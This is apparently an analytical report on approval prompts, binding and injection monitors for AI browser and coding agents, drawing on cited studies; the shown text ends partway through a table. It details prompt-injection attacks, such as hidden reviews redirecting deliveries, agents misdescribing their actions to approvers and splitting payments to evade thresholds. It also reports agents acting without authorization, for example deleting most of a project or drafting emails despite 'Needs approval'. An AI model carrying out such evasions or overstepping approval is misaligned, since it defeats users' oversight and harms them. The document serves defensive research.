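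A likely reason is that disclosing information often involves no step as recognizable as clicking a "buy" button. Suppose a user asks an agent to put a sales forecast in the Berlin team's folder. Two folders have similar names, and an outside contractor can open one of them. A rule to ask before sharing confidential information outside the company won't help if the agent doesn't know who can see the folder and believes that both are internal. Even if it asks, "Shall I save the forecast in the Berlin folder?", the user will probably say yes. OpenAI doesn't say how the agents' requests were answered in the test, so the results can't distinguish cases where an agent failed to ask from cases where it asked and the answer didn't help.

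OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, an announcement for business customers, reports that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol on an internal benchmark of the hardest business scenarios. The rates in the system card give a smaller reduction, 82% without the policy and 63% with it. The announcement's benchmark may have used different tasks or an earlier version of the model. The 63% figure is more relevant to someone choosing between the two models as OpenAI ships them.

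### Permission over a long session

Dots, which run on Astra, may work for days, and a user's permission can expire or change in that time. OpenAI wrote a special confirmation policy for them and gave it higher priority among the model's instructions than in Codex, its coding agent. On a harder selection of the workplace tasks, dots had a severe misalignment rate of 0.84%, slightly lower than Codex running the same model. This rate counts only severe outcomes, so it isn't comparable to the 3.0% in the table.

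An agent won't ask for new permission if it assumes an earlier one still applies. OpenAI also changed the permissions or scope of a task while dots were working. The agents responded correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 with an explicit permission change. They did worse when they had to infer the limits. In another test, dots worked through a chain of related tasks whose boundaries often shifted without the user mentioning it. OpenAI flagged moderate violations in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. There were no severe violations, but the agents sometimes carried information from one task into an unrelated one or edited a shared document without authorization.

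### Asking too often

An agent could get perfect recall by asking before every click. OpenAI's recall figures don't account for needless requests, and the cards don't give a false-positive rate for confirmations. OpenAI does publish a rate of needless refusals, which fell from 30% with the original Operator to 13% with the o3 version on its test of agentic tasks.

OpenAI tracks unnecessary confirmations in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it took conversations from real use, had the new model write the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. The labels for deceptive behaviour included "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" because earlier research had found GPT-5.1 doing this. But a needless question can stall a browser agent's whole task, while in a chat it delays the user by a few seconds.

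The missing figure, how many requests the user had to answer, matters more as models improve. On 1,000 tasks like those in the Astra test, the policy would prevent about 108 bad outcomes with Sol and about 4 with Astra. If Astra interrupts users as often as Sol did, each interruption prevents far less harm. The interruptions might still be worthwhile, since one of the four outcomes could be a large payment, but that is hard to judge without the missing figure.

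Users who tire of confirmation requests may tell the agent to stop asking. Testers OpenAI recruited to attack dots instructed a dot never to ask permission and to work entirely on its own. Early testing had exposed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and sought confirmation. OpenAI revised the policy, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it tested. The remaining attacks typically took a lot of preparation and needed either advanced techniques or a user who had given the agent very broad permission.

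## What an approval request shows and what it authorises

Suppose the agent stops before placing the shoe order and asks, "Order the running shoes for $89?" The user says yes. If the hidden review has already led the agent to change the delivery address, the shoes still go to a stranger. The request was accurate, but it left out the new address.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) say in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects the user only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it covers exactly the action that runs.

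In two-factor login, a password and a one-time code give little extra protection if the user types both into the same fake page, because the same attacker collects both. Typing "yes" in the agent's chat is similarly weak if someone else can write in that chat. The red-team study *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that double-checked before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner.

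### Attacks on the request

Kodathala and colleagues built 12 attacks on the approval process. In one, the user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent adds a blind copy to the attacker and describes the email accurately except for that copy. The researchers gave this request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they read the agent's description, and all refused it when they saw a card listing both recipients, which separate software had generated from the email itself.

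Existing designs varied widely. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, lets a tool's server send the user a question. The test software passed on the server's wording unchanged, so a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests. Microsoft's design for agent approvals did much better and rejected any action that changed after approval. But it relied on the surrounding software to limit the number of requests, and the researchers could open 50 at once.

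They also audited ten runtimes, the software frameworks that developers use to build and run agents. For eight approval mechanisms, they could measure whether approval was tied to the action. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed, because something could still change the action between approval and execution. A careful developer can close some of these gaps. The audit left out proprietary coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, so it is better evidence about the frameworks developers start with than about finished products.

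### Binding and trusted display

Tying an approval to one exact action is called binding. To test it, Kodathala and colleagues built a system called Agent Step-Up (ASU), which runs on a separate machine that the agent can't control:

1. ASU converts the proposed action into a standard record and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes.
2. It generates the approval card from that record and shows it on the user's phone.
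3. If the user approves, a cryptographic key on the phone signs a value that combines the digest, the request's identifier, a number used only once and the terms of any standing permission.
4. ASU runs the stored action. If the agent has sent different details in the meantime, ASU rejects them.

In scripted tests, attacks succeeded every time when the attacker changed the details after an unbound approval, used the approval twice, or extended an "allow similar" permission to a new recipient. None of these attacks succeeded against ASU, as expected, because it runs only the stored action.

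Binding doesn't help if the user approves the wrong action, so the display matters too. The researchers replayed 609 combinations of ordinary tasks and injected commands in which the agent falsely described what it was doing. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when a simulated approver saw the agent's description, and 3% when it compared the trusted card with the task. A second simulated approver, which accepted the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, did no better with the card because the card still included that explanation. Removing the explanation from the card cut the attack success rate for this approver from 54% to 5%.

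The language models caught 30% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Excluding those cases, they would have refused about 2%. Including the explanation on the card made almost no difference to the models' decisions. Nobody has tested whether it would influence people, but leaving it off seems safer.

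A trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer did as well as one on the phone in almost every test, but the attacker never controlled that computer's display in the tests. This suggests that a browser agent can reasonably show the approval request in the browser's own interface, as long as the browser itself is secure.

The researchers also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that ASU runs only what the user approved. The proof assumes that only the user can register a device and that the page showing the card follows the protocol. It also assumes that the user decides from the trusted details, which software can't guarantee.

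### A sound approval for the shoe purchase

*The Verifiable Action Card* applies the same approach inside a browser. Extended to the shoe order, it would work like this:

1. **Read the transaction.** When the agent tries to press the order button, the browser holds the click and reads the payee, amount, item and delivery address from the order it is about to send, including any hidden fields. It ignores the button's label and the agent's summary. In one of the paper's test attacks, a button labelled "Save draft" transferred 5,000 to an attacker.
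2. **Compare it with the request.** The browser flags important details that the user never supplied, such as a new address.
3. **Show it outside the page.** The request appears in the browser's own interface, which neither the page nor the agent can alter: "Pay Example Shoes $89 for one pair of running shoes, size 9. Deliver to 14 Mill Lane. You did not give this address." The most prominent button is "Deny".
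4. **Bind the approval.** The browser records the approved values and accepts the approval once. The developers of the system in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that a version with reusable approvals had a blocking rate of only 77.8%, which rose to 100% once each approval worked only once. On the shoe errand, a reusable approval might buy a second pair.
5. **Check again on sending.** If the payee, amount, item or address has changed, the browser cancels the approval and asks again. This stops a page that shows the right payee during approval and substitutes another at the last moment.

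Across several models, attacks on the prototype succeeded 78% of the time with no confirmation, 72% with an ordinary confirmation based on the page's label, and 0% with the card. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with the card (78%) as without confirmation (80%). But the approver was simulated and refused every request that the card marked as high-risk, so the 0% means only that the system flagged or blocked the attacks in this test. The test did not measure how many people would heed the warning.

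The prototype has no separate entries for an item or a delivery address. Adding them could be difficult because a shop's order button may send only a basket number, while the shop's server stores the other details. The shop would then need to give the browser an order summary that reviewers and other outsiders cannot edit.

### What payment rules already require

European payment law already requires a form of binding. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires banks and other payment providers to use "dynamic linking" for remote electronic payments that need strong authentication. The British copy of the relevant chapter, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires that the payer be made aware of the amount and the payee, and that the authentication code be specific to both. Kodathala and colleagues explain that changing either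 one invalidates the code. A thief who intercepts a code for an $89 payment to a shoe shop can't use it to send $890 to someone else.

The rule leaves the technical method open, according to an answer from the EBA, the European Banking Authority.

Dynamic linking would not stop the attack in the shoe example, because the shop is the right payee and $89 is the right amount. The bank's request would look correct while the parcel went to the wrong address. Kodathala and colleagues found a similar weakness in a card that showed only the payee and amount. In tests with an agent that described its actions honestly and a simulated approver that sometimes overlooked differences, 20% of attacks succeeded with this card, compared with 6% with the full card.

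Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases by agents uses mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the user signs a mandate for a particular cart after seeing the cart on a trusted display. An open mandate instead sets limits, such as a maximum price, for purchases made while the user is away.

In tests of AP2's reference software, attempts to disguise the amount or redirect the payment failed. The sample approval card was weaker because it displayed a name chosen by the merchant, while the mandate was tied to the merchant's identifier, so two different payees could look the same. Two payments that were each within budget could also exceed it together unless the developer's software kept a running total.

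### Requests that show a command but not its effect

An approval request can show the exact action and still show little of what it will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that an uninformative approval request contributed to the problem in 31 of them. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file. Public reports can't show how often this happens, because people don't report the approvals that went well.

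*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The paper's system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what changes, and then asks a language model whether to keep the result. It was tested on 102 tasks with hidden destructive code and 102 matching harmless tasks. When the approver saw the observed effects as well as the conversation, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%, and the share of harmless tasks wrongly blocked fell from 61.8% to 1.0%. When a model predicted the effects instead, harm fell to 3.9%, but wrongful blocks stayed at 61.8%.

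A browser agent's request to approve "Click Continue" has the same problem, since it doesn't show whether the click will place an order. A browser usually can't do a trial run of an order or email, because the action takes effect on someone else's server and, as Wu and colleagues note, a rollback can't undo it. The browser can still read what it is about to send and, where a site offers a preview, show it to the user.

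### What deletion and data-sharing requests would need to show

The best evidence from people is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected command leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks normal, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw invoices.

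The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval request. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
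| The same facts, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With more information, people approved fewer unsafe requests, but they took longer and also approved slightly fewer harmless ones. The benefit of the last version over the full log is uncertain, with a plausible range after adjustment from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. Even with the best version, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they probably expected trouble more than an ordinary user would.

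None of these studies tested deletion requests in a browser, so the suggestions here rest on reasoning. "Delete the selected emails?" is too vague. A better request would show the number of emails, their dates and main senders, and a few examples the user could open. It would also show whether the emails will go to the trash or be deleted permanently, and whether anyone else will lose access to them.

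For data sharing, Hossain and colleagues' results support showing the user's original limits and where the data came from. Showing who will be able to see the data also seems sensible, though this is untested. In the earlier example of the two Berlin folders, the request could read: "Save the sales forecast in Berlin. Seven people can open this folder, including one outside your company." The browser would have to get the list of people from the file service, not from the agent.

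### How much one approval covers

A user can also approve more than one action at a time, which means fewer interruptions but leaves more to the agent.

| Scope | What it would allow on the shoe errand | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One action | This order, with these details | Harm that builds up over several acceptable-looking steps |
| A whole plan | Buying the shoes and emailing the receipt | Details that were unknown when the user approved the plan |
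| A site | Any permitted action in the shop or mailbox | Unrelated actions on the same site, such as forwarding a private email |
| A session | Similar actions until the session ends | Injected commands that the agent reads after the approval |
| "Always allow" | Similar actions in future sessions | Later tasks for which the user would have refused |

A system that asks for approval one action at a time still needs to track earlier actions. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, an agent split a $500 payment into ten payments of $50, each below the amount that triggered an approval request. The attack succeeded every time until the researchers added a limit on the combined total.

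Payment law is again a useful model for approving a whole plan. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees, according to a question submitted to the EBA. By that standard, a plan for the shoe errand should name the shop, the maximum price, the delivery address and the recipient of the receipt. A plan that lists only the sites the agent will visit, as in the older version of Claude in Chrome's side panel, is closer to a site permission.

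Session permissions can be fairly narrow. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lets users approve an action once, approve it for the session under the same constraints, or deny it. But users may find it hard to tell how long a permission lasts. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined Claude Cowork in mid-2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. They also found that reopening an old session restored its permissions, and that the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though they had chosen "Needs approval".

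"Always allow" authorises more than any other approval option. Zhong and colleagues show a request from Codex to change one word in one file, with an option to stop asking about that editing command altogether. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) points out that such permissions accumulate, with no systematic way to narrow them again. Researchers have mostly neglected this problem too. Only 6 of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

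A standing permission can have tighter limits. When a user ticks "allow similar" in ASU, the recipient, account and web address stay fixed. Only the amount and some free text can vary, with a cap on the amount, and the permission expires after a set time or number of uses. In simulations of an agent trying to reach a new recipient, this option reduced the attack success rate from 20% to 0% for an approver that usually noticed changed details. For an approver that accepted 30% of requests without reading them, the rate rose from 30% to 70%, because a careless approval of the permission also covered its later uses.

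## How carefully people review approval requests

The careless approver in those simulations accepted 30% of requests without reading them. Real reviewers can do much worse. In a study Anthropic reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command, and 910 (86%) did.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code, its coding agent, in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary approval request changed to a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

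The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The rest of the overlap follows from those numbers:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

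If either the tester or the check could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers refused 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Whatever made a command hard for the classifier to recognise seems to have made it hard for people too.

Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people answer many approval requests. But the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start, and Anthropic does not say how many saw the dangerous command that late. Fatigue also can't fully explain the approvals, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on.

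### Approval rates in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the August article. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Most of the commands are probably safe, so an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. The rise from 93% to 97% could reflect less attention, a better model or a different way of counting. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve every request automatically. However, a user may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that users would spot a dangerous step.

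Many users avoid the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python script, which can do almost anything.

Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of their 290 reports of misused files. In one case, a user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

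### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the automated ones. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

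These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 automated ones each include six with serious harm. If the safety systems flag 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the automated ones, including all six harmful ones in each group, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind of session. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison is consistent with the controlled study, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

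### How far the results carry over to browsing

A browser user would probably do better than the testers. The testers had none of their own data at stake, whereas someone buying shoes is spending their own money. A request to email a named person is also easier to judge than a shell command. The shoe errand should produce about two requests, not 50, so the 17% from early in a session is a closer match than the 5%.

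Other differences suggest that browser users may catch fewer harmful requests than the testers did. Anthropic describes its test commands as clearly dangerous, but an attacker can make a harmful change, such as a new delivery address, look routine. The testers were also professionals who knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than someone approving a purchase while distracted.

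Anthropic published the study to justify making the automated check the default, which doesn't make the counts wrong. However, the article doesn't list the commands or show the requests, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The study measures how people typically review requests, not the best they can do. In both its March and August accounts, Anthropic still favours careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

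The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for browser agents, but it does show that having a reviewer guarantees very little, even when the danger is supposed to be clear.

### The closest studies of browser users

Researchers have published few user studies of confirmations in browser or computer-use agents, and the closest ones don't measure how often people refuse an injected command.

The study that best represents ordinary users is a simulation in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan recruited 113 people who did not work in the software industry and had them supervise an agent through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were part of the assigned task and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

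One group of 34 people had to answer a request for every action. They approved 40% of the unrequested ones:

| Unrequested action | Approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 |
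| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 |

Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. A traveller might welcome the call to the airport, and without it the approval rate drops to 32%. People approved a permanent deletion exactly as often as a $12 purchase, which is more worrying. No real money or files were at stake, so people might be stricter with their own.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people supervising OpenAI's Operator on websites with dark patterns, which are deceptive designs such as pre-ticked boxes. Participants almost always examined an action, such as placing an order, when the agent asked them to confirm it. Otherwise they mostly accepted what it did until something looked wrong.

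Supervisors avoided more of the tricks than people using the sites alone. According to the paper's table, they did better on 10 of the 16 types and worse on 2, and the other 4 were already at 100%. They avoided harmful default settings 80% of the time, compared with 33% for people using the sites alone. But this was often because people stopped the task when the agent surprised them, not because they had noticed the trick. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. A confirmation seems to get more attention than watch mode, but people still have to recognise the problem.

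*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that operates a browser and asks for approval before actions that might be irreversible. Twelve people used it for an hour, running three tasks at once, including a pizza order. Six thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to the cart, while four specifically wanted to approve payments. Many wanted to leave the agent working in the background, and one said that watching it constantly would defeat the purpose. The safeguards made some participants more comfortable looking away. The interviews don't show whether participants would catch a bad payment.

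The studies that do measure refusals give very different rates:

| Study | Reviewers | Bad requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers in coding sessions | One in a session | 14% |
| Yan | People outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers recruited through social media | 6 of 12 | 45% to 76%, depending on the display |

One possible explanation is how often the requests were bad. People have a reason to keep checking when every second or third request is bad, but after approving 40 harmless commands they have learned that checking is a waste of time. The studies also differ in their tasks, participants and displays, so this is only a guess. If it's right, the low rate may be more realistic in this respect, because most requests from a working browser agent will be harmless.

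At Operator's 92% recall, refusal rates of 14%, 60% or 76% would cut the risk from its mistakes by about 13%, 55% or 70% respectively, well below OpenAI's estimate of 90%.

### Why people approve without reading

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more about permission requests from coding agents. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

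The interviewees gave several reasons:

- **Volume and familiarity.** One said there was no way to go through all the requests. This person had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring because the requests were so similar.
- **Speed.** Another felt that clicking something every 10 seconds cancelled out the time the agent saved.
- **Deadlines.** A developer with three hours to deliver something described reading nothing and testing the result afterwards.

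Some people also relied on other protections, such as an isolated workspace that limits what the agent can damage. That can be a sensible reason to review requests less carefully, but it applies less to a browser agent signed in to the user's real accounts.

People probably overestimate how carefully they review approval requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the requests. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports from a preliminary study of 12 people that users often don't notice when their oversight lapses.

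Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference. For example, a browser might stop asking about emails after a user approves 20 in a row, even though the user may have approved them only because they were tired.

### Asking less often

The obvious remedy is to send fewer requests, which Kodathala and colleagues found technically feasible. In their tests on 97 harmless tasks, their approval system asked for confirmation an average of 0.75 times per task, and the agent still completed all 97.

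It's less clear that people review the remaining requests more carefully. In Yan's study, a second group of 44 people used an automated reviewer that let eight routine actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that answered all 18 requests. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but there was no sign that people became more careful. They may have assumed that the reviewer had already dealt with anything serious. Eighteen requests may also be too few to tire anyone, so the automated reviewer could help more over a long day.

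A third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those asked every time. This was mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead did so automatically.

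Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision until the user is busy and the agent is waiting, even though it looks cautious. Every attempt to read private data in the simulation was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without hindering the task, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Participants in all three groups still reported feeling highly in control. Yan can't determine why the third group approved more, because its members saw requests only for the categories they had set to "ask".

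Kodathala and colleagues simulated fatigue by assuming that each request makes the user more likely to approve the next one. The best policy depended on how strong they assumed this effect to be, and they conclude that asking less often helps only if the remaining requests are the important ones. It would probably help to stop asking about shopping carts and keep asking about payments, but an agent that simply asks half as often might fail to ask about a payment.

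### Grouping steps into a plan or a batch

A browser agent can also ask the user to approve several steps together. Users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests, which suggests that they engage more with plans, and many of Magentic-UI's participants edited the agent's plan before letting it start. But nobody tested in either case whether users would notice a dangerous step. A plan approved at the start also won't include steps that an injected command adds later.

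Checkpoints during the task are another option. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that places checkpoints where they should save the most time, balancing the disruption to the user against the work of finding and redoing mistakes. In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, 39 preferred this to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The tasks included managing a shopping cart and editing images, with errors the user could correct. High-risk actions still need their own approval request, because an agent could send a mistaken email between checkpoints.

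Zhong and colleagues instead let a coding agent work freely on files while their system holds back the changes until the user reviews them in one batch. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. A browser agent could similarly let the user review email drafts or a filled cart together before it sends or buys anything, but it can't hold back information it has already typed into a hostile page.

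### Making severe actions harder to approve

If most requests are easy to dismiss, a browser could reserve a more demanding kind of request for rare, severe actions. For example, it might make the user type the payee's name before sending a large payment. Salerno and colleagues propose stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse, but tested neither. In their survey, 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The deleted timesheet in Yan's study suggests that people may not always do what they say.

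Research on browser security warnings is somewhat encouraging, because users heeded many of the warnings in a large field study. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), which covered more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, found that users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections and 33% of Firefox's, but fewer than a quarter of either browser's warnings about malware and phishing. Wang and colleagues give a higher figure for warnings about insecure connections, writing that users click through more than 90% of them.

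People evidently don't ignore every warning, and the gap between the two browsers suggests that design may matter. But a malware warning interrupts someone who had no wish to visit a dangerous page, while an agent usually requests confirmation for something the user wants done. A user who rejects the shoe order has to go without the shoes, or at least start again. A stronger request would also lose its effect if it appeared for every purchase, so it would work only if the browser could tell severe actions from routine ones.

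## Monitors that scan pages for injected commands

A user sees an approval request only after the agent has read the page and chosen its next action. A page monitor can raise an alarm earlier, and it interrupts the user, if at all, only when it finds something suspicious.

### From page to alarm

The monitor receives the same material as the agent, which may be a screenshot, the page's text or the result of a tool such as a web search. It then estimates how likely the material is to contain an instruction aimed at the agent. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Perplexity and two universities, describes a small detector that handles text as follows:

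1. It cuts the page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens.
2. It scores each window separately.
3. It takes the highest window score as the score for the whole page, so a command buried in the fiftieth review counts as much as one at the top.
4. It raises an alarm if the page's score reaches a set threshold.

*WebSentinel* (2026) describes a different method, which picks out segments of interest and checks each one against the rest of the page. An instruction to forward an email, for example, would be out of place among reviews of running shoes.

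### Pausing, blocking or warning

Operator's monitor paused the session and showed the user a dialog quoting the suspicious text. The user could keep the session paused or mark the text as safe (screenshot in Willison, 2025). On the shoe errand, the pause would stop the agent at the product page, before it could change the address. The user needs the quotation because the review is hidden on the page. But the agent has to wait for the user's answer, and a user who has seen several false alarms may mark the text as safe without reading it.

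Chrome's monitor blocks actions that result from flagged content, so the user doesn't have to judge the text. It is hard to decide which actions those are. Forwarding a private email would clearly result from the review, but adding the shoes to the basket also depends on the page, because the agent reads the price and sizes there. Parker doesn't explain how Chrome distinguishes these cases.

Claude Code receives flagged content with a warning to treat it as suspect and return to what the user asked for. The agent can still finish the user's task, so a false alarm does little harm. However, the same model reads both the warning and the attacker's text, so the protection depends on the warning having more influence.

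A monitor can also withhold the entire page. When Chen and colleagues replaced flagged pages with a notice, the share of harmless tasks that their test agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. An attacker could also exploit withholding by posting a product review containing an injected command, which could stop every protected agent from buying the product.

### Operator's monitor and the one-day patch

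Operator's monitor, from January 2025, is still the best documented in a commercial browser agent. OpenAI tested it on 77 attacks from sessions in which testers tried to break the system. It caught 76 of them, a recall of 99%, and Operator didn't fall for the one it missed, which was a borderline case. With so few attempts, the true miss rate for attacks of this kind could plausibly be as high as 7%.

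The monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 90%. Precision depends on the share of attacks in the test, so in ordinary browsing, where attacks are rare, a much larger share of alarms would be false. OpenAI also ran the monitor on 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, and it flagged 46, or about one in 300. Willison's screenshot shows a false alarm. A user was making a meme with the caption "I can assist with any user request", and the monitor paused the session because the caption might conflict with the user's instructions.

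During one session, testers found new attacks that the monitor often missed. OpenAI updated it and raised recall from 79% to 99% in a day. Retraining the agent usually takes longer. Google can also send fixes to Chrome users quickly through automatic updates.

But the 99% describes attacks OpenAI already knew about. The 79% is probably a better guide to how the monitor would do against new ones, and even that may be too high if the test included older attacks. OpenAI doesn't say whether it held back some of the new attacks to test the update fairly, or whether the update caused more false alarms. Within a month of Operator's launch, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got an attack past its defences, including the monitor.

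To find new attacks before outsiders do, OpenAI has since trained a model to attack its own browser agent. According to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the model found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports, and OpenAI uses such findings to improve both the agent and its monitoring. This should shorten the time an attack goes unnoticed, but the article gives no figures for how well the monitor handles attacks that the model didn't find.

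### What Google and Anthropic publish

Chrome's classifier checks every page the agent sees, in addition to Chrome's usual scanning for scams. It runs while the planning model chooses its next action, so it adds no delay if it finishes before the model does. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't flag everything that might influence the model, but gives no recall or false-positive rate.

Anthropic's probe for Claude Code scans files, web pages and other tool results before they reach the agent, so any warning arrives with the suspicious text, before the agent acts on it. Anthropic also reports detailed error rates in the article that describes the probe, but these are for a separate classifier that checks the agent's actions.

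Anthropic says its browser extension uses classifiers that scan all untrusted content for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive page elements. It publishes attack success rates for the whole agent, which don't measure the classifiers' own recall. The Decoder reports that the attack success rate reached 0% across 129 browser scenarios with the newer model Opus 5.

| Product | What the monitor does after an alarm | Published accuracy of the monitor |
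|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Pauses and asks the user | 99% recall, 90% precision, 46 of 13,704 harmless screens flagged |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Not specified | None |
| Claude's browser extension, November 2025 | Adjusts the model's behaviour | None |
| Gemini in Chrome, December 2025 | Blocks resulting actions | None |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Adds a warning | None |

An attacker would learn very little from a recall figure, though companies may have good reasons to keep some other details secret. Without that figure, outsiders have to rely mostly on academic tests of other detectors.

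### False alarms on real pages

Chen and colleagues built the most realistic of these tests from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They took about 603,000 pages that the agent's own classifier had flagged and added others that matched suspicious phrases. After removing duplicates, they had three language models vote on whether each page contained a real injected command. Only 58,036 pages passed the vote, so at most about one in ten of the classifier's alarms was correct by this standard. The researchers don't say how the classifier was tuned, and its developers may have accepted many false alarms to miss fewer injected commands.

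The finished collection has 38,675 pairs of pages, each made up of a page with an injected command and a copy without it, so a detector can't do well just by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer. Most of the commands came from live websites. The table shows how some of the detectors performed on the pages' HTML. Recall is calculated from the accuracy and false-positive rates that Chen and colleagues report.

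| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
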